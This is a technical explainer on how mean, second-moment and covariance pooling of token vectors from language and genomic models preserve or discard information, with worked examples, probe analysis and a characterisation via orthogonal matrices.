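# What the mean, covariance and higher moments of token vectors preserve

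## What is a pooled token statistic, and why is it a moment?

A sequence model is a neural network that processes text, DNA or protein sequences as a series of small pieces called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and may be a single nucleotide in a genomic model. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called the token vector. A small classifier can also use these vectors to predict what a gene does, or whether a language model's answer is likely to be right. Such a classifier usually needs an input of fixed size, but the number of token vectors varies with the length of the sequence. Pooling turns these vectors into one summary of fixed size.

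The usual summary is the average of the token vectors. Another is the average of the products of their coordinates. Statisticians call these averages moments, and much of what we can predict about the information in a pooled summary follows from treating it as a moment.

### Tokens, layers and probes

Most current language models are transformers. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer computes its token vectors. Each token starts as a one-hot vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. An embedding matrix turns this vector into d numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into every token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The word "bank" therefore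 starts with the same embedding in every text but ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

The model's width d is the same at every layer, and 4,096 is a common value for language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For a sequence of T tokens, one layer produces a matrix X with T rows and d columns, where row t is the token vector x_t. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses this layout for a model of width 1,024. Its matrix has about 31,000 rows, one for each token in 256 text sequences, excluding the padding that brings short sequences up to a common length. For pooling, X holds the tokens of only one sequence.

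*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe as a small classifier trained on the frozen internal vectors of a larger model. "Frozen" means that training changes the probe but not the model. The simplest probe is linear. It gives a vector x the score w·x + b, where w is a weight vector, b is a constant, and w·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. One can train a linear probe on single tokens or on one pooled vector per sequence, as EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* explains.

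There are plenty of ways to pool. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which compares readouts from five families of DNA models, tries these:

- the mean of the token vectors
- the largest value of each coordinate
- the vector of a special summary token (the CLS token)
- the vector of the last token
- averages that favour or select the tokens with the longest vectors

For language models, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) treats the mean and the last token as the two standard settings, and also tests averages over the last five or ten tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes attention pooling, in which a trained query vector q scores each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear probe takes the weighted average as input.

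Only some of these are moments. The mean is one, but the last token's vector and the coordinate-wise maximum are not, because they are not averages over tokens. Attention pooling divides the average of exp(q·x_t) x_t over tokens by the average of exp(q·x_t). It is closely related to a moment but isn't one, because these are not averages of plain products of coordinates.

### Sequence, multiset and distribution

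Averaging token vectors removes both their order and their number. Suppose there are two possible tokens, a and b, each with a fixed vector. The sequences "a b b" and "b a b" differ in order but are the same multiset, which *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines as a set of distinct elements with a multiplicity, or count, for each. The longer sequence "a b b a b b" is a different multiset, with two a's and four b's, but it is still one third a and two thirds b, so its mean is the same.

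The empirical distribution records those proportions by giving each of the T token vectors weight 1/T, so a vector that occurs k times has weight k/T. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) treats a text's token vectors as an empirical distribution and the mean-pooled vector as its first-order statistic.

If a has the vector (1, 0) and b has the vector (0, 1), the token vectors sum to (1, 2) for both three-token sequences and (2, 4) for the six-token one, but their average is (1/3, 2/3) for all three. Averaging therefore loses the token count, which the sum preserves.

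Xu and colleagues studied this problem in graph neural networks, where a node must combine the vectors of a varying number of neighbours. They found that a sum can capture the whole multiset if each vector is first passed through a suitable map, while a mean captures only the proportions and a maximum captures only which elements occur. *GNN-VPA* (2024) gives a small version of the same counterexample, in which {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1} both have average (0.5, 0.5) in one-hot form. It divides the sum by the square root of T instead of by T. For one-hot vectors, the coordinates of the result then add up to the square root of T, so the count can be recovered. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) extends the point to higher moments. When the number of items varies, the moments must be combined with another quantity that reveals that number, such as the mean multiplied by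 a suitable function of it. With a probe, the simple fix is to supply T as an extra input.

It is unclear how much losing the count matters, because attention itself works on proportions. Meyer and colleagues rely on two properties of an attention layer: reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and repeating the whole input leaves each token's output unchanged. They therefore replace a sequence with its empirical distribution. Real models add positional encodings, which mark each token's place, and the framework extends to most types of these. The a-and-b example is too simple for such models, which would generally compute different vectors for the b's in "a b b" and "b a b". Pooling discards the order and number of the vectors it receives, but the vectors themselves can carry traces of order and length, and some of these may survive the averaging.

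### Mean, second moment, covariance

The mean is

μ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T.

Its entry i is the average of coordinate i over the tokens. The second moment replaces each token vector by its outer product with itself. Writing a prime for the transpose, the outer product x_t x_t' is a d by d table whose entry (i, j) is coordinate i of the token times coordinate j of the same token. Averaging these tables gives

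M = (x_1 x_1' + x_2 x_2' + … + x_T x_T') / T = X'X / T.

For the covariance, one subtracts the mean from every token before taking the outer product:

Σ = average over tokens of (x_t − μ)(x_t − μ)' = M − μμ'.

The last step expands the product into four terms, x_t x_t', −x_t μ', −μ x_t' and μμ', whose averages are M, −μμ', −μμ' and μμ'. Textbooks often divide a sample covariance by T − 1 to correct for estimating a larger population from a sample. Here the T tokens are the whole distribution, so the divisor is T, as in Hara and colleagues' definition.

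Anyone who knows μ can convert M into Σ and back, but without μ the two matrices are not interchangeable. Adding the same vector to every token vector leaves Σ unchanged but generally changes M. Reversing the sign of every token vector leaves both matrices unchanged but changes the mean to −μ.

*Estimating Higher-Order Moments Using Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (Sherman and Kolda, 2019) follows the same pattern to any order, defining the moment of order k as the average of the k-way outer product of each vector with itself. This moment is a table with k indices, and each entry is the average over tokens of a product of k coordinates, which may repeat. The moment of order 1 is the mean, and the moment of order 2 is M.

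The published names are loose. In recent work on probes, "covariance" often refers to M, with no mean subtracted. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, starts from X'X/T and compresses it with two learned projections. Goodfire acknowledges that "second-order pooling" would arguably be more precise, since the compressed matrix need not be symmetric and subtracting the mean brought no improvement. Sarfati and colleagues use the same construction and label it "uncentered". Goodfire's later *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* applies covariance-based pooling to the differences between the vectors of a reference DNA sequence and those of a mutated one, which subtracts a reference sequence rather than the mean. Hara and colleagues do subtract the mean. *When Rank Rises as LLMs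 Degrade* computes both quantities on the same tokens, using a covariance for one measurement and the uncentred Z'Z, where Z is its token matrix, for another.

### A sequence of three tokens

Take a sequence with T = 3 and d = 2, whose token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Every entry of μ and M is the average of one column in this table.

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 1 squared | Coordinate 1 × coordinate 2 | Coordinate 2 squared |
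|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x_3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

So μ = (1, 1), and M has rows (5/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 5/3). Every entry of μμ' is 1, so subtracting it from M gives Σ with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Computing the off-diagonal entry directly from the centred tokens gives the same value. The centred tokens are (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and the products of their coordinates are 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3.

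### What a linear probe on a moment computes

For the mean, a linear probe can work in either order. It can average the token vectors and score the result, or score every token and average the scores:

w·μ = average over tokens of w·x_t.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the second route, which it calls mean pooling. A practical advantage is that the individual scores can be shown as a heatmap over the text. The two routes give the same result because the score is linear. They generally give different results if one squashes each token's score into a probability before averaging.

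The same exchange works for the second moment. A linear probe on M has one weight for each entry, so its weights form a d by d matrix W. Its score, apart from the constant b, is the sum of all products W_ij M_ij. This is the Frobenius inner product ⟨W, M⟩, and it is the readout that Sarfati and colleagues use on their compressed matrix. Each M_ij is itself an average over tokens of coordinate i times coordinate j. Moving that average to the outside gives

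⟨W, M⟩ = average over tokens of x_t' W x_t.

The expression x_t' W x_t is a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of a single token. A linear probe on M therefore gives the same result as scoring each token with this polynomial and averaging the scores.

The same argument works for moments of any order k. A linear probe on the moment of order k equals the average over tokens of a polynomial in which every term has degree k, and every such average is a linear probe on that moment. If the weights are the k-way outer product of a vector a, the polynomial is (a·x_t)^k, by a lemma that Sherman and Kolda state for symmetric tensors. To include terms of lower degree, one can either supply the lower moments as well or append a constant coordinate 1 to every token vector before pooling. Two sequences therefore have the same moments up to order k if and only if every polynomial of degree k or less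 has the same average over their tokens.

This is different from averaging first and squaring afterwards. In the three-token example, let w = (1, 1). The token scores are 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, and its square is 4. The squares are 1, 1 and 16, and their average is 6. The gap of 2 is the variance of the scores, w'Σw. For a general W,

⟨W, M⟩ − μ'Wμ = ⟨W, Σ⟩.

The gap arises because μ_i μ_j and M_ij average over different pairs of tokens. The product μ_i μ_j averages coordinate i of one token times coordinate j of the other over all T² pairs, while M_ij averages only over the T pairs that match a token with itself. Even a more powerful probe on the mean cannot recover M_ij. A sequence of three tokens all equal to (1, 1) has the same μ as the example, but the off-diagonal entry of its second moment is 1 instead of 4/3, and no function of μ can return both values.

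The formula also shows that subtracting the mean affects what a linear probe can compute. Because the mean changes from sequence to sequence, ⟨W, Σ⟩ is not the average of one fixed polynomial over the tokens. The term μ'Wμ is quadratic in μ, so a linear probe generally cannot compute ⟨W, Σ⟩ even when it receives both μ and M, although a nonlinear probe with the same inputs can.

### How many numbers a moment has

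Since the order of multiplication does not matter, M_ij equals M_ji, and higher moments repeat their entries even more often. Sherman and Kolda give the number of distinct entries in a moment of order k as the binomial coefficient C(d + k − 1, k). For d = 4,096, the mean has 4,096 distinct entries, the second moment has 8,390,656 and the third has 11,461,636,096.

Some of these statistics can be larger than the sequence they summarize. A sequence of 1,000 tokens at this width has about 4.1 million numbers, fewer than half as many as its second moment. The second moment is smaller than the sequence only beyond 2,048 tokens, and the third moment only beyond about 2.8 million. The size of M is one reason Goodfire compresses it.

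One can compute the average of (a·x_t)^k without building or storing the table of moments, by taking each token's dot product with a, raising it to the power k and averaging the results. This takes roughly T·d multiplications. Sherman and Kolda use this to approximate a moment with a small number r of directions a. Each iteration of their method takes on the order of T·d·r operations, whereas a method that works from the full table needs on the order of r·d^k.

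## What does the mean of the token vectors keep?

The mean μ of the token vectors x_t keeps the average of every linear feature and nothing else about their distribution. A linear feature is a score w·x_t along a fixed direction w, such as one that separates polite words from rude ones. Its average over the tokens is w·μ. Each entry of μ is also the average of a linear feature, because a single coordinate of x_t is a linear feature.

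An average does not show how the scores are spread over the tokens. An average of 0.1 could mean that one token in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, or that every token scores 0.1. But if a feature's score is always 0 or 1, the average is the fraction of tokens with that feature.

### The mean as a table of word frequencies

With one-hot vectors, every feature is of this kind. For "the dog saw the cat", the mean has 2/5 in the position for "the", 1/5 in the positions for "dog", "saw" and "cat", and 0 elsewhere. This table of word frequencies, p, is the whole empirical distribution. The second moment adds nothing to it, since the product of two different coordinates is always 0 and the square of a coordinate equals the coordinate. The mean loses only the order of the words and the length T, and multiplying p by T gives the word counts.

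Real models use dense vectors, which are much shorter than the vocabulary. Let E be a table with one row for each of the V words in the vocabulary and d columns. The mean is then

μ = E'p,

which weights each word's vector by the word's frequency and adds up the results. This gives d equations for V unknown frequencies, plus one more because the frequencies sum to 1. V may be 50,000 while d is a few hundred, so many different frequency tables can have the same mean.

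In a vocabulary of four words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a text made of the first and third words has the mean (0, 0), and so does a text made of the second and fourth. The two texts share no words, but no probe on the mean can tell them apart. Hara and colleagues call this kind of loss a collapse, and found that modern text encoders are fairly robust to it. If we remove the fourth word, the other three vectors form a triangle. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners in exactly one way, so the mean always determines the word frequencies. The same holds in d dimensions for up to d + 1 words whose vectors are in general position.

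### Recovering the counts

A vocabulary is usually far larger than d + 1, but any one text uses only a small part of it. *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018) uses this sparsity to connect summed word vectors with compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few weighted sums of its entries. Each of the d coordinates of the summed vector is a weighted sum of the text's word counts. To recover the counts, one looks for the list with the smallest total of absolute values that gives the same vector sum. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

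*On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (Khodak, 2018) cites the standard guarantee that, for random word vectors, recovering any text with k distinct words requires a dimension d on the order of k log(V/k), where V is the vocabulary size. For 100 distinct words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 620 times an unspecified constant.

Trained word vectors don't satisfy the usual conditions for this guarantee, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. A particular text can still satisfy a geometric condition, which requires a direction a that gives every word in the text the same score a·x = c and every other word in the vocabulary a lower score. A text whose mean has score c then cannot contain any of the other words, because they would lower the average. In the four-word example, a = (1, 1) gives the first two words a score of 1 and the others a score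 of −1, so the mean (1/2, 1/2) can come only from equal shares of the first two. No such direction exists for the first and third words, whose vectors lie on opposite sides of the origin. Arora and colleagues also require c to be positive, because they work with sums whose number of terms is unknown.

They tested recovery on film reviews from two datasets, with vectors of 50 to 1,600 dimensions. Word vectors trained on Amazon product reviews needed half as many dimensions as random vectors for near-perfect recovery. The advantage disappeared when the researchers picked words at random instead of using real documents, and at 200 dimensions the trained vectors did worse than random ones. They attribute the advantage to training, which places words that often occur together close to each other and so makes it easier to separate the words of a real document from the rest of the vocabulary.

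A classifier may not need to recover the word counts exactly. A linear classifier using the 1,600-dimensional summed vectors classified 89.2% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 88.3% for one using the full word counts. On a question-classification dataset, the classifier using word counts did slightly better, with 86.8% correct compared with 85.2%.

All of this assumes that a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. In a transformer, each occurrence of "bank" has its own vector, so the row for "bank" in E would have to be the average of its vectors in that text. E then changes from text to text, so the recovery method no longer has a fixed table to use. If the model's vectors contain a linear feature that indicates which word a token is, the mean still keeps the average of that feature.

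### Dilution

Each token contributes x_t/T to the mean. Replacing one token therefore moves the mean by a tenth of the difference between the old and new vectors when T = 10, and by a thousandth when T = 1,000.

Whether a probe can detect such a small change depends on the other tokens. If a feature scores exactly 0 on all of them, an average of 0.001 is enough to show that it occurred. Usually the other scores vary, and if they do so independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√T. A single token with a score of 1 then shifts the average by about 1.6 standard deviations when T = 10, but only 0.16 when T = 1,000.

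*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) proves a general version of this. In its model, every token vector is random noise, and positive examples also contain a fixed signal of strength θ in R randomly chosen tokens. A linear classifier on the mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of θR/√T, so if R stays fixed, the signal must grow in proportion to √T to remain detectable. A classifier with a single attention layer can in principle detect a signal that grows only logarithmically with T, because it can give more weight to the tokens that contain it.

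The same ratio shows when averaging helps. If a fixed fraction of the tokens contains the signal, R grows in proportion to T, and the ratio improves as √T. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) report a result that fits this pattern in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions and averaged its vectors over the 128 tokens it generated for each. They then checked whether captions with similar averages belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. The averages matched the vision model better than the vectors at any single token position. Averaging over the prompt's tokens brought no such gain, and the match was much weaker (an alignment score of 0.184, against 0.410 for the generated tokens). In this type of model, a token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that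 point, so the vectors of early prompt tokens cannot reflect the rest of the caption.

Other kinds of pooling can do better than the mean when only a few tokens matter. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares mean, maximum and last-token pooling for detecting environmental, social and governance content. Last-token pooling worked best for the environmental task, and maximum pooling worked best for the social and governance tasks.

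Another remedy is to leave out irrelevant tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this when training a probe for high-stakes conversations. The chat format adds the same marker tokens to every example, and these made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. A fixed number of markers takes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one, which adds variation unrelated to the stakes. If the share were the same in every text, a linear probe could compensate with larger weights.

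Equal weights also affect how an encoder learns. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out that training through a mean sends the same gradient, scaled by 1/T, to every token's vector, whether the token is a content word or a comma. The encoder can still learn to give some words longer vectors, which then count for more in the mean.

### Length in the norm of the mean

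*Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) found that a small neural network could often predict a sentence's length from the mean of its word vectors. This was surprising because the mean formally discards the number of tokens. The network chose among eight length ranges, from 5–8 words to 34–70, and was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range.

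The mean might predict sentence length because some words are typical of long sentences. Adi and colleagues tested this by replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that a main reason was that the norm of the mean, ‖μ‖, shrank as sentences got longer.

To see why, suppose the token vectors are independent draws from a distribution with mean m. The squared norm of μ is the average of x_s·x_t over all T² pairs of tokens. For two different tokens, the expected product is ‖m‖². For the T pairs that match a token with itself, it is larger by some amount v, the total variance of a token vector. So

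expected ‖μ‖² = ‖m‖² + v/T.

If m is zero and every token vector has norm 1, the typical norm of the mean is 1/√T. Going from 10 to 20 tokens reduces it by 29%, but going from 1,000 to 1,010 reduces it by only 0.5%. The norm therefore distinguishes lengths best among short texts, as Adi and colleagues also observed. Repeating a sentence leaves the norm unchanged, because the norm indicates length only when longer texts bring in new words, as they usually do, whose vectors partly cancel.

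Many applications divide the mean by its norm, but this does not always remove the information about length. If m is not zero, the means of longer texts also point more closely in the direction of m. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives a formula for the cosine between two means, which measures how closely their directions agree. The formula implies that the cosine between μ and m is about 1/√(1 + ρ/T), where ρ = v/‖m‖². With the values from the paper's simulation (d = 4,096, ‖m‖ = 10 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate), this cosine is 0.44 for 10 tokens, 0.84 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000.

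In Mitra and Kumar's formula, the effect is largest when m has an intermediate length. If m is zero, the means have no direction to approach. If m is very long, even short texts have means close to it, so extra tokens change little. The formula therefore only partly supports their argument that a stronger shared direction makes the effect larger.

The effect of text length on cosine can be large enough to mislead researchers. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after late 2022, while liberal users changed much less. The evidence was the average cosine between comments, using mean-pooled vectors from the encoder DeBERTa. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups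 remained.

When the same 20,000 comments were cut to different lengths, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Cutting a text also changes the context of the words that remain, so averaging may not explain the whole increase. For all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained for sentence similarity, the average cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) also reports that, across 4,410 examples, none of the 368 coordinates of its text embedding correlated strongly with length. The norm could still reflect length, because it depends on all the coordinates together and can shrink while each coordinate still averages zero.

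### What a nonlinear probe can add

A nonlinear probe on the mean cannot recover information that averaging removed, but it can compute functions of the mean that a linear probe cannot, such as its squared norm, Σ_i μ_i².

The mean also determines the product μ_i μ_j. Suppose coordinate i is 1 for negations, coordinate j is 1 for words of praise, and both are 0 otherwise. The product is positive exactly when both features occur in the text. No linear probe can detect this reliably. A text with only negations has the averages (1, 0), a text with only praise has (0, 1), and an even mixture has (1/2, 1/2). A linear probe's score for the mixture is halfway between its scores for the other two, so it cannot be higher than both.

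The product of the two features' means does not show whether the features occur in the same token. That requires the second moment. The mean is enough to show that some tokens have both features only when the features are common enough. For example, if 70% of tokens have one and 60% have the other, at least 30% must have both. For features that can also be negative, even a product of zero is ambiguous, because positive and negative scores may have cancelled.

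Dilution also shrinks the product more than it shrinks each average. If each feature occurs in only one token, the product is 1/T², which is one hundredth for 10 tokens and one millionth for 1,000. A probe can avoid the squaring by checking each average against a small threshold and then combining the two results, but it still has to detect a shift of 1/T in each average.

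## How does the second moment record features that occur together?

Entry (i, j) of the second moment M averages the product of coordinates i and j within each token, so it depends on which features occur in the same token. Two sequences can therefore have the same mean but different second moments. For example, sequence A has the token vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0), so one token has both features and the other has neither. Sequence B has (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each token has one feature.

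| Statistic | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| M_11 and M_22 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| M_12 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Σ_12 = M_12 − μ_1 μ_2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

No probe on the mean can distinguish A from B, but a linear probe on M needs only the entry M_12.

If both features are always 0 or 1, M_ij is the fraction of tokens that have both. Subtracting it from μ_i gives the fraction with feature i but not j, and subtracting it from μ_j gives the fraction with feature j but not i. The remaining tokens have neither. In the earlier example, where 70% of tokens have one feature and 60% have the other, M_ij gives the exact overlap, while the means only show that it is at least 30%.

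The second moment is harder to interpret when features are graded. An average product of 0.01 over 100 tokens could come from one token that scores 1 on both features while the rest score 0, or from 100 tokens that all score 0.1 on both. If scores can be negative, the products can also cancel. Two tokens with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give M_12 = 0, although both features are active in both tokens.

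The features don't have to be single coordinates. For any two directions u and v,

u'Mv = average over tokens of (u·x_t)(v·x_t),

which a linear probe on M can compute with the weights W = uv'. Goodfire relies on this when it compresses M with two learned projections. Each entry of the compressed matrix is the average product of two learned features, so training can choose which pairs of features to keep.

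### A motif inside or outside a loop

Goodfire motivates the method with an example from RNA. A strand of RNA can fold back on itself, so that some stretches pair up into stems while others stay unpaired and form loops. Many proteins bind to RNA only where a particular short sequence, called a motif, lies in an accessible loop. Goodfire's example has two strands that each contain the motif and a loop. The protein can bind to the first strand, where the motif is in the loop, but not to the second, where the motif is in a stem.

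Suppose each strand has 200 nucleotides, with one token per nucleotide. One coordinate is 1 on the 6 nucleotides of the motif, another is 1 on the 10 nucleotides of the loop, and each is 0 elsewhere. Their averages are 0.03 and 0.05 in both strands. The average product is 0.03 for the binding strand, where the whole motif lies in the loop, and 0 for the other strand, where none of it does. Dilution still reduces the average product. If the binding strand had 2,000 nucleotides and the same motif and loop, its average product would be 0.003.

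A real model has many coordinates besides those in the example, and some of their averages would probably differ between the strands, which might help a probe on the mean. The example also assumes that each token's vector already records whether its nucleotide lies in a loop. This depends on whether the nucleotide pairs with another, which may be far away, so the model has to bring this information into the vector before the second moment can combine it with the motif.

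Goodfire gives the same reason for using covariance-based pooling to predict whether genetic variants cause disease. That method pools differences between two sequences, so the entries of M describe features that the mutation changes at the same position. A motif and a loop that the mutation leaves intact contribute nothing to M.

### Second moment or covariance?

M_ij measures how often two features occur together, while Σ_ij measures how much more or less often they do so than if they were unrelated. Three ten-token sequences whose features are always 0 or 1 show how much M_ij and Σ_ij can differ.

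| Tokens with feature i | Tokens with feature j | Tokens with both | M_ij | Σ_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

We need M_ij to tell whether any token has both features, as in the RNA example. The covariance alone is misleading because it is zero when every token has both features, and negative in the second row even though two tokens have both. We need Σ_ij to tell whether the features occur together more often than expected by chance. The second and third rows have the same M_ij, but the features overlap less than expected in the second row and more than expected in the third.

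Goodfire found that subtracting the mean did not help. This may be because its tasks depend mainly on whether features overlap at all, but Goodfire did not test this explanation.

Leaving the mean in can also make training harder. If the model adds 10 to both coordinates of every token in the 200-nucleotide example, M_ij becomes 100.83 for the binding strand and 100.80 for the other, while the covariances stay at 0.0285 and −0.0015. A linear probe that also receives μ can remove the effect of a fixed offset exactly, because the offset adds only 10μ_i + 10μ_j + 100. But the probe must still learn from a difference of 0.03 between two numbers near 100, which may be difficult without rescaling the inputs.

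### What the second moment cannot add

With one-hot vectors, the word frequencies p in the mean already determine both matrices:

M = diag(p) and Σ = diag(p) − pp',

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In "the dog saw the cat", the covariance between "dog" and "cat" is −1/5 × 1/5 = −0.04. This looks like evidence that the words avoid each other, but it only reflects the fact that a token cannot be two words at once.

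If each word has a fixed dense vector, M still depends only on the word frequencies, but it can preserve information about them that the mean loses. In the earlier four-word vocabulary, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the two texts that share the mean (0, 0) have different second moments, with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1). For each pair of words with opposite vectors, μ gives the difference between their frequencies and M gives the sum, so together they determine all four frequencies.

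M also does not record pairs of features that occur in different tokens. "The film is good, not long" and "The film is long, not good" contain the same words, so with fixed word vectors they have the same second moment, even though only one of them praises the film. The product μ_i μ_j cannot show which word is negated either. A transformer can solve this by adding a "negated" feature to the vector for "good", which puts the pair in one token. Adding position information to the token vectors before pooling can also help. Recording a combination of three features in one token generally requires a third moment.

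The second moment M does not determine the mean, because reversing the sign of a token vector leaves its outer product unchanged. For example, the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same second moment as (−1, −1) and (0, 0), but the first pair has mean (1/2, 1/2) and the second has mean (−1/2, −1/2). If every feature is always 0 or 1, M does determine the mean, which is its diagonal.

For other features, one can append a constant 1 to every token vector. The second moment of the longer vectors has the blocks

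[ M  μ ]
[ μ'  1 ],

so it contains both statistics. Reversing the sign of x no longer goes unnoticed, because (−x, 1) is not the negative of (x, 1). Some models may already have a suitable direction. If u·x_t equals the same nonzero constant c for every token, then Mu = cμ, and one can recover the mean from M by dividing by c.

### What the mean and second moment discard together

Suppose X_1 and X_2 are the token matrices of two sequences of the same length T and width d, and write **1** for the column of T ones. The two sequences have the same μ and M if and only if

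X_2 = QX_1 for some orthogonal matrix Q with Q**1** = **1**.

An orthogonal matrix is one with Q'Q = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by it preserves all lengths and angles.

To prove one direction, suppose X_2 = QX_1. Then X_2'X_2 = X_1'Q'QX_1 = X_1'X_1, so the second moments agree. Multiplying Q**1** = **1** by Q' gives Q'**1** = **1**, and therefore X_2'**1** = X_1'Q'**1** = X_1'**1**. Dividing by T shows that the means agree too.

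For the other direction, append a column of ones to each matrix, and call the results A and B. Equal means and second moments imply A'A = B'B. For every list of coefficients c, the vectors Ac and Bc then have the same length, because ‖Ac‖² = c'A'Ac = c'B'Bc = ‖Bc‖². If two lists give the same Ac, A sends their difference to zero, so B does too, and the lists also give the same Bc. Sending Ac to Bc is therefore a well-defined linear map that preserves lengths. It is defined only on the space spanned by the columns of A, but we can extend it to all T dimensions by matching the remaining perpendicular directions in any way that preserves lengths and angles. The result is an orthogonal matrix Q with QA = B. The first d columns of this equation give QX_1 = X_2, and the last gives Q**1** = **1**.

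Each feature's T scores form a vector in T-dimensional space. M determines the lengths of these feature vectors and the angles between them, and μ determines their dot products with **1**. Rotating all the feature vectors together around the axis **1** preserves these quantities but generally changes every token vector.

Reordering the tokens is a special case. With two tokens, the only suitable matrices are the identity and the one that swaps the tokens, so μ and M determine the two vectors of sequence A or B up to order. With three tokens, the matrix can be a rotation by any angle, and only a few of these rotations reorder the tokens.

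A simple choice of Q for any length T is (2/T)**1****1**' − I, which replaces each token vector x_t with its reflection through the mean, 2μ − x_t. The earlier three-token sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) becomes (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 0), which has the same mean and second moment. But the number of tokens with both features rises from one to two. So with graded features, even μ and M together do not determine how many tokens contain both.

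Longer sequences can vary more without changing μ or M. If the token vectors are in general position and T is at most d + 1, the sequences with a given μ and M form a family with (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 free parameters. For 1,000 tokens of width 4,096, that is 498,501 parameters, or about 12% of the 4.1 million numbers in X. When T is larger than d + 1, the count is (T − 1)d − d(d + 1)/2. For 100,000 tokens of the same width, that is about 98% of the numbers in X.

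Statisticians use this freedom to protect confidential data. In *Random orthogonal matrix masking methodology for microdata release*, Ting, Fienberg and Trottini (2008) multiply a table of personal records by a random orthogonal matrix. This mixes the records but preserves the mean and covariance, the statistics needed to fit a multivariate normal distribution. They state that their method includes every other method that preserves these statistics, which corresponds to the "only if" part of the theorem. *Information preserving regression-based tools for statistical disclosure control* (2019) describes a related way to generate synthetic records with the same variances and covariances.

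Ding, Miao and Wu (2020) point out in *On the Privacy and Utility Properties of Triple Matrix-Masking* that someone with the masked table can fit exactly the same linear regression as with the original. If the data are continuous, the masked table is not enough to recover the individual records. Knowing that a column contains only yes-or-no answers may rule out some candidate tables, but it cannot rule out a table with the original records in a different order.

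Likewise, most matrices QX contain token vectors that no input to the model would produce. Someone who knew exactly which vectors were possible could rule out these matrices, which might leave much less uncertainty than the parameter count suggests. But a small probe trained on pooled statistics has no list of possible vectors.

The freedom can also produce very different data. Alexander, Meng and Wei (2020), in *Targeting Kollo Skewness with Random Orthogonal Matrix Simulation*, simulate financial returns with an exact target mean and covariance. They use a result by Ledermann and colleagues that, in this section's notation, describes every such sample as

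X = **1**μ' + √T LA,

where A'A = Σ and the columns of L are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and sum to zero. This form requires T to be at least d + 1. One can choose any suitable L, and the choice matters. Alexander and colleagues criticize an earlier algorithm because its simulated returns have long periods of almost no activity between bursts, whereas their own method is meant to produce realistic returns. Samples of either kind can have exactly the same mean and covariance.

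Goodfire explains what the second moment loses with the singular value decomposition, which factors the token matrix as X = USV'. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Then

M = VS²V'/T,

because U'U = I. V contains the directions that the tokens span, and S measures how strongly they vary along each one, without subtracting the mean. U, which describes how each token combines these directions, cancels.

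Knowing μ as well as M recovers a small part of U, the sum of each column, because μ = VSU'**1**/T. Replacing U with QU leaves those sums unchanged exactly when it leaves μ unchanged, which restates the theorem.

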